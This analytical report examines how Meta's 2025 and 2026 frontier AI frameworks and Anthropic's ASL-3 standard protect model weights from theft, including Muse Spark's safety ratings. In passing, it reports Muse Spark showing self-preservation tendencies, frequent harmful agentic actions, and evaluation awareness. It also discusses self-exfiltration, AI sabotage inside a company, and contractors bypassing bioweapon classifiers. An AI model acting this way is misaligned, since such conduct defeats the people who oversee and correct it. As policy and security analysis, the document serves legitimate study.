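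Meta appears to have published little else in 2025 about how it protected weights. Its announcement of the framework focused on release decisions and the benefits of open source, and did not mention theft. In December, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Meta a D- for information sharing, the lowest grade among eight companies, although that category has ten indicators and the grade is weak evidence about weight security in particular. In its 2026 framework, Meta first promised to include an overview of its weight security in each model's preparedness report.

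None of this shows that Meta's security was poor. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's documents may not reflect what it does, and Meta may have had strong controls that it chose not to describe.

### The case for saying little

The qualifier drew attention as soon as Meta published the framework. 9to5Mac's *Meta says its future AI models could have 'catastrophic outcomes'* quoted the security sentence as a frank admission that Meta's measures might not be sufficient. That is a fair reading of "technically feasible", and any honest company would have to admit the same. But it leaves out the implication of "commercially practicable" that Meta might not use every measure that would work.

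Commentators on AI safety forums concentrated on those two words, arguing that the pledge amounted to protecting the weights when it suited Meta. This goes a little too far, because a company that skipped a cheap and standard control would break even this pledge, but the objection is hard to answer for expensive measures. The Center for AI Policy complained more generally that nothing in the United States required Meta to keep its safety promises. Meta does not seem to have replied publicly to any of these criticisms.

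Meta could reasonably defend keeping its pledge general. Publishing its network layout, or the names of the people with access to the weights, would help thieves. Security measures also go out of date quickly, and no company can promise that nobody will ever steal from it. Meta withheld the detailed steps of its threat scenarios for a similar reason, as it wanted to understand better how to balance transparency and security.

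These arguments justify leaving out some details, but not as many as Meta left out. A company can name an attacker class and an auditor without revealing much, as in the invented SL3 pledge. According to Stelling and colleagues, Amazon went further, describing its security arrangements over nearly three pages and including the encryption standards it uses. Amazon has a commercial motive to advertise its security because it sells cloud computing, but it evidently did not think this much disclosure would help thieves.

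Security measures change quickly, which is a reason to promise a result rather than a list of tools. Google DeepMind makes this point in the framework that METR excerpts, where it names security levels even though it expects the concrete measures behind each one to "evolve substantially".

A security pledge doesn't need to promise absolute protection. RAND defines its security levels by the attackers that a system can *probably* defeat. Microsoft says its security for high-risk models should protect against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which allows for occasional failures. Meta could have made a similar pledge and reserved "technically feasible" for the hardest cases.

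Naming the attackers would have had a drawback, because a company that claims it can stop criminals hints that it is less sure of stopping foreign intelligence services. A service that can probe the company's defences itself would probably learn little from the hint, and careful wording can soften it. Magic, a small AI developer, promised to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors", which sets a direction without describing any weakness.

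The greater risk to Meta would probably be to its reputation, and perhaps to its legal position. If it had pledged to stop criminal gangs and one then stole a model, outsiders would have strong evidence that its security had fallen short. Under the 2025 wording, Meta could reply that better protection had not been commercially practicable. A company would understandably prefer to keep that reply available, but doing so doesn't keep information from thieves.

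Even if Meta had named attackers, it would have answered only one of the six questions. xAI states that its security is sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information, a bolder claim than any of Meta's. But Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 0% for security measures because it did not explain what its standards involved.

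## How Meta rewrote both pledges in April 2026

Meta published the second version of its framework on 8 April 2026, together with a safety report on its new language model, Muse Spark. Of the main revisions listed in the change log, the most important for the two pledges is that all three tiers "now permit proceeding" once Meta has validated mitigations that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. In the 2025 version, the headings of the top two tiers were prohibitions.

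| Tier | 2025 heading | 2026 heading | Test in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with Mitigations | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
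| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario |

The new heading changes the high tier less than it seems to. Meta's 2025 instruction for a high-risk model was to reduce the risk to moderate, after which it could release the model. Meta now bases the rating on the model's risk before mitigation, so a publicly available model can be rated high-risk. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, for example, rated the model's chemical and biological capabilities as probably high-risk before safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

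Meta removed its pledge to stop development in the critical tier. It wrote in the introduction to the 2025 framework that if it could not mitigate a critical-risk model, "we will stop development and implement the measures outlined in Table 1". The 2026 introduction has the same sentence without the words "stop development and".

Meta also removed the four-step pause procedure, including the step that let it add threat scenarios and then move the model to a lower tier. Meta can still remove scenarios when it revises the framework, and it "may choose to reevaluate certain models" afterwards. But the framework no longer prescribes changing the scenarios in response to a model that has just failed its assessment.

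### A lower bar for most ratings

Under Meta's definitions, a model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor in it. This is much easier to show than unique enablement, which requires the model to be an essential controlling factor. Meta also deleted a glossary sentence that could keep a Meta model out of the critical tier because a rival's model was equally capable.

Meta also changed the baseline for comparison. In 2025, it covered only outcomes that nobody could bring about with existing tools. It now asks what people could do with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", and in its cyber scenarios, it compares an attack's cost with what would be feasible without frontier models. A competitor's dangerous model therefore no longer makes Meta's own model look harmless. The old baseline remains in uplift studies, where the control group may still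 use existing AI models.

Meta also set some numerical thresholds, which it had considered premature in 2025. Its cyber testing starts with simple hacking challenges. If a model solves fewer than 75% in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back that deployment until harder tests are complete. One example of a high-risk result is a model taking over a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off any standard alarms. The condition about alarms largely settles the dispute over the earlier break-in example, where an expert objected that nobody had been defending the test network.

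These changes answer some criticisms of the 2025 text. The Center for AI Policy had objected that Meta would treat a model as critical only if it had all the skills for an attack. Now, automating a single step can count towards a high rating if Meta's experts have identified that step as a bottleneck for attackers. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had called the threshold for cyber outcomes very high. The first cyber outcome in the 2025 text required a break-in at a company with best-practice security, but the matching scenario now requires only security typical of that kind of organisation.

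A numerical threshold can still be lenient. In Meta's example for biology, a model would have to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the prompts in BioTIER, a test of requests that could help someone develop biological weapons. The requirement drops to 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around the safeguards. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to 60% of the prompts in those tests and still pass, although Meta says it may require more in riskier cases.

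One of the two criteria for the critical tier still uses the phrase "uniquely enable". A model meets this criterion if deploying it could uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context. Meta can therefore still avoid meeting the criterion by proposing a narrower release. Meta also added a reference to new risks that it cannot "adequately characterize or bound", apparently so that a risk it cannot measure counts as one it cannot mitigate.

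### Danger before deployment

A model now also falls into the critical tier if its continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, for example during training or while engineers are building tools around it. It doesn't have to be unique, and Meta doesn't first have to fail at mitigating the risk.

For chemical and biological weapons, Meta says critical risk covers dangers that arise before full deployment, "including scenarios involving weight exfiltration, internal usage, and model autonomy". The definition now includes theft, at least in this domain. This is an improvement on 2025, when the rating depended on the planned release and excluded theft.

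It is unclear how broadly Meta means this to apply. A thief can remove a model's refusals, so almost any model that is high-risk for biology would help a group that stole it. On a literal reading, nearly all such models would be critical. Meta evidently doesn't read it that way, since it rated Muse Spark as probably high rather than critical. It may be considering how likely a theft is, but that depends on Meta's security, and Meta says it assigns ratings before applying any safeguards.

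None of the three domains has a numerical threshold for the critical tier. The cyber thresholds stop at the high tier. Meta added the third domain, loss of control, in 2026. It decides between high and critical in that domain after more threat modelling and a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

Meta defines loss of control as a situation where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system with the potential for significant real-world impact, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. The two outcomes it lists are losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. The first covers automated AI research, which was missing from Meta's 2025 list of harms. One initial test is whether a model can reliably complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. If it can,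 Meta tests it on work typical of its senior research engineers.

These outcomes don't include self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of Meta's systems. Meta lists self-exfiltration, along with nuclear and radiological risks, among emerging threats that it considers too poorly understood to evaluate rigorously. Self-exfiltration therefore has no threshold of its own, though "model autonomy" may cover cases where it would help with a chemical or biological attack.

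### Whether a stop remains

Meta no longer promises to stop developing a critical-risk model, but it explains why development might have to stop. In Meta's view, the security such a model needs, including tight limits on who can access the weights, is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development takes a larger team than those limits allow. Meta will continue only if it has completed its risk assessments and has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

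Suppose a Meta model halfway through training could already help a small group make a known chemical weapon. Meta restricts access to the weights to six people, and training stops because the other 80 engineers on the project have lost access. The six-person limit can't continue once they return, so Meta needs another safeguard before it restarts training. Teaching the model to refuse requests won't protect against someone who steals the weights and retrains it. Meta could try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. It could also let the engineers work through software that makes the weights hard to copy, as RAND proposes for SL3.

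RAND's approach casts some doubt on Meta's premise. If 80 people can train a model without being able to copy it, strict protection and development are compatible, though the work may be slower. Meta would still be bound by its promise if the premise were false, because the requirement for validated safeguards doesn't depend on it.

The 2026 framework still bars Meta from continuing to develop a critical-risk model that it cannot make safe. The rule is stricter than before because more models can trigger it and the safeguards must be working before development resumes. In 2025, Meta only had to have "identified" adequate mitigations.

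But the text gives Meta more room elsewhere. The table of tiers says Meta may proceed with development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which it doesn't define and which is a looser condition than reducing the risk to moderate. The 2025 pause began as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a threat scenario, whereas the new rule applies once Meta assesses that a model could meet one of the critical tests. There is no provisional critical rating to pause training during that assessment. Meta still doesn't promise to delete the existing weights or take them offline.

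I would not call this the abandonment of the pledge, as the new heading might suggest.

### The two security sentences

Meta also rewrote the security column of the table, though its change log mentions only "security processes commensurate with the threshold".

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: access | "strictly limited to a small number of experts" | "heightened access controls to model weights", with named officers in charge |
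| Critical: threats | Hacking or exfiltration | Tampering or exfiltration |
| Critical: qualifier | "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable" | Unchanged |
| High: access | "limited to a core research team" | "heightened access controls to model weights" |
| High: threats | Hacking or exfiltration | Tampering or exfiltration |
| High: qualifier | None | None |

The new access limit is weaker. The old phrase "a small number" was vague, but Meta would have struggled to defend giving 2,000 people access to a critical-risk model's weights. Under the new wording, it could describe that as heightened control if 5,000 people had access before. Meta also promises only to "initiate protocols" for heightened controls, which it could do before removing anyone's access. The passage on incompatibility suggests that Meta still has tight limits in mind, but the table doesn't require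 them.

The new controls apply to the weights, whereas "access" in 2025 probably included using the model. Meta's deployment rule now covers internal use, so staff should not get a critical-risk model until Meta has reduced the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta follows that rule, it probably protects better than the old one.

Adding "tampering" covers a threat missing from the 2025 text, such as an employee secretly training the model to behave dangerously when it receives a particular phrase.

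Meta again qualified its promise for critical-risk models and left the one for high-risk models unqualified. The critical-risk promise no longer mentions "security protections", which the high-risk promise includes in addition to access controls. Meta rewrote both promises and still qualified only one, so careless drafting is a less convincing explanation for that difference than it was in 2025.

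The qualifier that protection be commercially practicable may matter less than it did, because Meta has made development conditional on reducing the risk. If the best protection Meta considers commercially practicable still left a dangerous model easy to steal, the qualifier would allow the weak protection, but it would not allow Meta to continue training. This holds only if Meta counts theft as part of the risk, which it does explicitly only for chemical and biological weapons.

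### Officers and a baseline

Meta now names the posts responsible, whereas the 2025 text referred only to a leadership team. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to that officer, assign each model's tier. Either or both may oversee the access controls for a critical-risk model. The director is also responsible for carrying out risk assessments, publishing reports and updating the framework, and the Chief AI Officer must approve deployment.

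This makes it clearer whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong, but it gives two officers a lot of power. Meta is developing a procedure through which employees can report breaches of the framework, anonymously or by name, with protection against retaliation. The reports will go to the same two officers and to Meta's internal governance team, which also reviews risk practices periodically. The board oversees compliance, but Meta doesn't require an outside auditor to check the security of its model weights.

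Outside the table, Meta has added a baseline of security controls for the frontier models it releases under the framework. The controls are meant to protect weights against theft or tampering by "internal and external threat actors". The promise has no exception for cost, but Meta doesn't list the controls, name a RAND level or describe the attackers further.

The phrase "models we release" also leaves the baseline's scope unclear. It may not cover a model that Meta withholds because it is too dangerous, and the theft of that model would matter most. Meta might count internal deployment as "release", since its glossary uses the two terms loosely, but the sentence doesn't specify this. Meta calls strong weight security "important" during the development of a model that may enable a catastrophe, which is an opinion and not quite a promise.

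Timing remains a weakness. A model's risk tier determines which security measures Meta must implement "before the model can be considered for deployment". The new rule for critical-risk models helps, but Meta can continue training a high-risk model without a stated deadline for adding its extra protection.

### What Meta has to report

Meta promises a preparedness report for each release of a frontier model, closed or open. The report will cover Meta's risk assessments, test results and reasons for deployment. It must also include an overview of how Meta protects the weights against internal and external threats, which gives outsiders at least one regular source of information about Meta's security.

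Meta may redact trade secrets and anything the law allows it to withhold, but it should explain the redactions where it safely can. An "overview" could be a paragraph or ten pages. Meta doesn't have to state how many people can reach the weights, what kind of attacker its controls should stop, or whether anyone has tested those controls.

Meta also has to publish a report only if it releases the model, so it could keep a critical-risk model inside the company without publishing one. It promises to assess the risks of internal use regularly and to give "relevant authorities" a summary "as appropriate", but the public may never see that summary. If a released model is involved in a major incident, Meta will update its report. A theft of the model's weights would presumably qualify, though Meta doesn't give that example.

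Under Meta's framework, reports are due "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". On 12 October 2026, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced that developers could use the company's new model that day through its programming interface and coding service. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Meta had published risk ratings in a model card but said a full report with more safety evaluations would be available "soon". A report published after launch is less useful for judging Meta's weight security, but the framework's wording seems to permit it.

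### Meta's reasons and the response

Meta called the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). It said that its approach to safety had to scale with more capable models, and that it had broadened the risks it evaluates and strengthened its deployment decisions. The standards would apply whether a model was open, closed or available through a controlled API.

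"More rigorous" is a fair description of the new tests and reporting duties, but a poor one of the change from a small number of experts to heightened controls. Meta's post did not mention that change or the removal of "Stop". In the framework, Meta promises to justify each modification in the change log, but the April entries describe the changes without giving reasons.

The rewrite seems to have drawn little independent comment. Fortune (2026) mentioned the updated framework in its launch-day coverage of Muse Spark and reported that the model had refused 98% of potentially dangerous requests on one bioweapons benchmark. That result is evidence about the model as Meta offers it to users, but only weak evidence about what a thief could do with the weights.

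Version 2 appears to be current as of December 2026. Meta applied its test for high risk again in July, in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, and assessed Muse Wonder in the same three domains in October. Meta has promised to update the framework at least every twelve months, so the next version is due by April 2027.

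## What Meta disclosed about protecting the Muse Spark models

Muse Spark was the first model Meta released under the 2026 framework, and Meta kept the weights private. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, described this as a pivot away from the open releases of the Llama series. Because the weights of Meta's flagship model were no longer public, somebody might now want to steal them.

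Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April 2026, nearly three weeks after the launch. It is more than 150 pages long, and less than one page covers the security of the weights.

### How Meta rated the model

Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before mitigations, and moderate or lower after them. It rated the model moderate or lower for cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta had not shown that the model would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, but wrote that it could not rule this out. It therefore chose the high rating, which seems right for a risk of this size.

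Muse Spark scored 49.7% on VCT, a test of practical virology. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about the same. Meta described Muse Spark's results in biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting as substantially above those of human experts.

Meta also tested the model on bottlenecks that tend to stop real attackers, such as acquiring, producing and delivering an agent. Muse Spark scored 66.7% on chemical threats, 50.0% on biological threats and 92.0% on carrying out an operation. The best of three open models, which Meta didn't name, scored 53.3%, 56.3% and 92.0%. A model that anyone could download matched or beat Muse Spark on two of the three tests. Under the 2025 framework, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added little to what was already available, but the 2026 baseline rules out that argument.

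To reduce the risk, Meta made the model refuse dangerous requests, added systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and began monitoring users' activity over long periods. With these safeguards, Meta AI, the assistant that runs on Muse Spark, refused 98.0% of BioTIER prompts and 99.4% of prompts in a test about chemical agents.

By July, Meta could also no longer rule out high cyber risk from Muse Spark 1.1 before mitigations. The model solved 92.9% of Cybench's hacking puzzles on a single attempt, up from 65.4% for the first version, but still scored only 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, a harder benchmark. Meta again rated the risk remaining after mitigations as moderate or lower in all three domains.

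### The five security practices

In its 2026 framework, Meta promises an overview of how it protects a released model's weights. The overview in its April report is five short bullet points.

Meta keeps a central inventory of its weights, recording where they are and how it classifies them from the start of a model's life until after release. It also looks for unregistered copies. These measures are useful because they deal with forgotten copies and cover weights before they have a risk rating.

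Meta gives each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, a sensitivity score and applies stricter controls as the score rises. A half-trained model that did well on an early biology test could therefore get more protection before it has a tier. Whether this happens depends on the "range of factors" behind the score, which Meta doesn't list.

On access, Meta says only that it limits who can reach the weights, using "read/write preventive controls and layered defenses". Limits on reading make the weights harder to copy, and limits on writing make them harder to tamper with. Meta doesn't say how many people have access or whether they can copy the weights.

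A central detection and response operation continuously monitors for unauthorised access, tampering or theft, and has tools to investigate and contain incidents. But Meta doesn't mention a cap on outgoing data of the kind RAND suggested. Without one, a thief might finish copying the weights before anyone reacts.

Meta also has staff who study potential attackers, and it uses their findings to improve its defences. They presumably have a view about who would want Muse Spark and what those groups can do, but Meta doesn't share it.

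All five practices are sensible. The list is more informative than anything Meta said about weight security in either framework, but it could also describe security at almost any large company with valuable files.

### What the security section leaves out

Unlike Anthropic in its ASL-3 Security Standard, Meta doesn't name a class of attacker that its controls should stop. It also doesn't give a security level, either RAND's or its own, and the five practices could fit a company at RAND's SL2 or SL4.

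Meta also discloses no security test results. It doesn't say whether anyone has tried to steal the model weights as a test, how far they got, or how quickly the security team noticed. It mentions no outside audit.

Meta was much more open about the model's behaviour than about its security. It brought in Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, and published Apollo's awkward finding that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, meaning that the model often recognised a test as a test. When Meta introduced these reports, it promised that they would describe where its evaluations fell short, but the security section contains no evaluations.

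The framework also calls for an overview of both internal and external threats, but the five practices don't distinguish employees from outsiders or mention the model itself as a possible thief. In Agentic Misalignment, a test of how models behave when acting as agents, Meta found that Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took none. That rate fell to 1.1% in Muse Spark 1.1. Meta also reported that the original Muse Spark showed some tendency towards self-preservation in controlled settings, but it struggled to pursue a hidden goal alongside its main task, so a covert theft by the model seems unlikely.

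Meta's 2026 framework required heightened access controls for Muse Spark's weights because Meta rated the model high-risk before mitigations. Meta doesn't say which controls it added to meet this requirement, so readers can't tell whether it complied.

In July, Meta wrote two sentences about the security of Muse Spark 1.1's weights, saying that it continued to use the same practices. By then the model was far better at hacking, and outside developers could use it through an API. Meta may well have tightened its controls in response, but it didn't say so.

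### Why Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning

Malicious fine-tuning means retraining a model to remove its refusals or to make it better at something harmful. Meta left this out of its assessment of Muse Spark because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". That assumption is sound for people who use Meta AI, since they can send requests to the model but can't change it.

Anyone who stole the weights could change the model and use it outside Meta's monitoring. Meta's final rating of moderate or lower therefore holds only while the weights stay secret, and the public evidence that they will is the five bullet points.

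Meta did run one test that comes close. It made a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, without alignment training, to find out what the model could do when it didn't refuse. The results give a rough idea of what a thief would have after removing the refusals, but not of how much more dangerous the model could become if the thief then trained it on, for example, methods for producing a pathogen. The helpful-only version is itself a security problem, because anyone who stole it would have no refusals to remove. It ought to have one of the highest sensitivity scores in the inventory.

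The planned release also affected which dangers Meta examined. Meta hadn't fully assessed the most advanced biological outcome on its list, in which a group with extensive resources develops a weapon with new capabilities, though it believed the model might pose similar risks there. It considered this outcome less relevant while Muse Spark was available only in Meta's own products, and said it would do the full assessment when a future deployment called for it. But such a group might steal the model before then.

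Developers can test how dangerous a model could become after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes how researchers retrained its open model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they separately trained it on capture-the-flag challenges. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level for biological risk. OpenAI was studying a model it intended to publish, so it's slightly unfair to hold Meta's April assessment of a closed model to the same standard. The comparison is fairer for the models whose weights Meta published later in the year.

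### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta returned to releasing open models in August. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) reported on 10 August that Meta had released Muse Glimmer, an open model, and had promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks.

Muse Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from Muse Spark. In its model card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces, Meta argues that the framework doesn't strictly apply because Muse Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark and so isn't "Frontier AI". Meta assessed it anyway and rated it moderate or lower in all three domains. It ran tests only for chemical and biological risks, and inferred the cybersecurity and loss of control ratings from those of the original Muse Spark. On the virology test, Muse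 Glimmer scored 37.0%, well below Muse Spark and below Kimi K3, a larger open model that scored 48.0%.

That inference is reasonable for general ability. But Meta rated Muse Spark on the assumption that users couldn't retrain it, and anyone can retrain Muse Glimmer. The card doesn't report a test of malicious fine-tuning, though the omission is probably tolerable for a model this small with fairly modest biology scores.

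It is harder to excuse for Muse Spark 1.2, which has 816 billion parameters. Meta published its weights as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, about nine weeks after the promise. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by a team at Meta, says the open version had extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when it runs without a larger system's guardrails.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. It doesn't name a risk tier, and refers readers to a model card for detailed results. The final rating was presumably moderate or lower, since the 2026 framework doesn't allow a release when the remaining risk is higher. The rating before mitigations was probably high in at least one domain, because Muse Spark 1.1 had already reached that level in two.

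Meta also said that a full evaluation report would be available "soon", but as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public record of one. The announcement calls the framework the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". This may just be a new name for the April text, as the post describes no change to the rules.

The missing report matters more than a late report on a closed model would, because safety training is the main protection left once the weights are public. PyTorch announced support for fine-tuning on the day of the release, which is normal for a published model, and most developers will use it for harmless purposes. But a model that resists misuse without guardrails may stop doing so after retraining, and neither announcement mentions a test for this. If Meta ran such a test, the results would be among the best evidence on whether the weights were safe to publish.

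According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open shares its base model with the later Muse Spark 1.3, so part of what a thief would gain by stealing the 1.3 weights is already public.

### Whether Meta has rated a model critical

There appears to be no public record of Meta placing a model in the critical tier. The top rating in its reports on Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 is "high." Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a version that coordinates several agents on one problem, kept the original Muse Spark's ratings.

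If Meta has rated any released model critical-risk, it is most likely Muse Wonder, the more advanced model it launched in October. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Meta was keeping Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, who as Chief AI Officer is one of the two people who assign risk tiers, said that Meta generally doesn't open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. This doesn't show that Muse Wonder is critical-risk, and such a rating would probably have made news. An unreleased model could also have the rating without a public report.

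## Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic has specified which types of attackers it aims to stop from stealing its models, which Meta has not done in either of its frameworks. The fullest account is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and dropped several of its strictest rules, but it still uses the security standard it met that month as its benchmark.

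### How a capability sets the level of security

In the 2025 policy, a capability threshold is an ability that would make a model too dangerous for its existing protections. Once a model reaches a threshold, Anthropic must have a specified set of safeguards in place. The company calls these sets AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards, and each includes deployment safeguards against misuse by users and security safeguards against theft. Every Anthropic model had to meet at least ASL-2, whose security safeguards should stop most opportunistic attackers.

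| Threshold | What the model could do | Security standard |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 expected |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 |
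| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | ASL-4 at least |

Anthropic described ASL-4 security only as protection against weight theft by state-level adversaries. It planned to add details in an update, but replaced the policy before doing so. It also set no threshold for hacking, which it listed as a capability to investigate further. So a model that was dangerous only because it could break into networks would not have needed ASL-3 security, whereas Meta's frameworks do cover that case.

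Under the policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Meta reasoned similarly when it rated Muse Spark high-risk, but Anthropic had made this a general rule. Anthropic had to do a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or after six months of other improvements. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Anthropic aimed to finish testing within about a month, so a dangerous model could still spend several weeks under ASL-2 security.

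Anthropic's testers also had to assume that someone might steal the weights, so they had to test versions without safety training and leave some margin for a thief who improved the model in the following months. For Muse Spark, by contrast, Meta considered only users without access to the weights.

### Which attackers ASL-3 should stop

A company that meets the ASL-3 Security Standard should be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic listed who counts.

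| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Terrorist organisations and corporate spies | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build new attacks on unknown software flaws |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Insiders who have access to systems that process the weights, or can request it |
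| Employees without such access | |

Anthropic left out the states and the ten or so elite groups because the model should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, though further testing would have to confirm this. This reasoning fits CBRN-3, the lower weapons threshold, fairly well. A model at that level might help a science graduate make a weapon, but a state with a weapons laboratory already employs people who know how. If the tests showed that the model could help the state's experts too, it would have crossed CBRN-4, and Anthropic expected to need ASL-4.

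But the argument covers only what the thief would do with the model. An intelligence service could pass the weights to a militia it supports, or lose them to another thief.

ASL-3 should stop an intelligence service that sends one malicious email to thousands of companies, but it need not stop the same service from carrying out an attack designed for Anthropic alone. Anthropic could lose its weights to the second attack and still meet its own standard.

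RAND's SL3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 both require protection against crime syndicates, but only SL3 also requires protection against employees with substantial access. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

### The footnote on insiders

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Six weeks later, in version 2.2, it promised to mitigate "basic insider risk" and excluded all insiders it classed as sophisticated, whether or not a state was involved.

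The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. A careless engineer who can request an hour of access to the weights counts as a sophisticated insider, while a highly skilled hacker in the sales department counts as a basic one. The standard therefore excludes the people best placed to steal the weights. An engineer bribed by a criminal gang, for example, was presumably in scope in March but out of scope by mid-May.

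Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision" in its list of policy versions. That is an odd label for changing which attackers the standard should stop, particularly as Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect later the same month. The timing doesn't prove that the company would have failed the old test, but seeing it pass that test first would have been reassuring.

Critics on AI safety forums objected that hundreds of people might have the opportunity and motive to access the weights, and that some of them didn't work for Anthropic. The footnote doesn't define "insider", so the term may cover staff at another company that hosts Claude on its servers.

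Anthropic published its defence in the changelog of version 2.2. For CBRN-3, it argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said a universal jailbreak, a prompting technique that reliably gets round a model's safeguards, is more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees capable of theft add little to the risk. For AI R&D-4, its main worry was an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which generally doesn't require stealing weights.

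The argument about sabotage is stronger. A single employee who posts the weights online gives an unguarded model to everyone who downloads them, which is the outcome Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic also can't recall a leaked file the way it can patch a jailbreak. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on its first use of the standard, describes theft as a way to get the persistent, unrestricted access that is central to its threat model. In Anthropic's favour, very few employees would want to do this, and a thief might sell the weights to one buyer instead of publishing them.

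People can also reach an unguarded model without a jailbreak or a theft. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. These included, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block requests about biological weapons. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. The incident somewhat supports Anthropic's view that theft isn't the most likely route, but the contractors, much like insiders, already had some trust.

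Anthropic didn't present the exclusion as permanent. When it announced Claude Opus 4, it said it would keep improving its measures against more sophisticated insider threats. Anthropic also argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals for governments, that frontier developers should protect against threats "from both outside and inside the company".

### The required showing and Claude Opus 4

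Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model had crossed CBRN-3, but it couldn't rule out that the model needed ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to CBRN weapons, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore applied the standard as a precaution and reserved the right to return to ASL-2. It also wanted to practise with the new protections before it definitely needed them.

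"Precaution" slightly undersells the policy, since Anthropic had already promised to treat a model it couldn't clear as though it had crossed the threshold.

To meet the security standard, Anthropic must satisfy criteria on threat modelling, security frameworks, audits and third-party environments. The table lists the main parts of the security frameworks.

| Criterion | What Anthropic asked of itself | What it reported in May 2025 |
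|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Map the attackers, the assets and the routes of attack, and plan how to revise the map | Six routes, including employees' devices, suppliers and break-ins at offices |
| Access controls | Physical security, encryption and as little access to the weights as possible | Approval by a second person, hardware keys, restricted storage locations |
| Lifecycle security | Only trusted code and hardware in the systems that build models | Vetted suppliers, signed code changes, a list of programs allowed to run on staff devices |
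| Monitoring | Look for threats and weaknesses, and lay traps for intruders | Central logs, automatic alerts, decoy systems |
| Staffing | Roughly 5 to 10% of employees in security or related work | 5.2% |
| Audits | Plans for independent checks and for attack tests by leading experts | Outside audits of the early design, regular attack tests |
| Third-party environments | Document how models meet the criteria on a partner's systems | Partners must have equivalent controls, such as access approval and audit logs |

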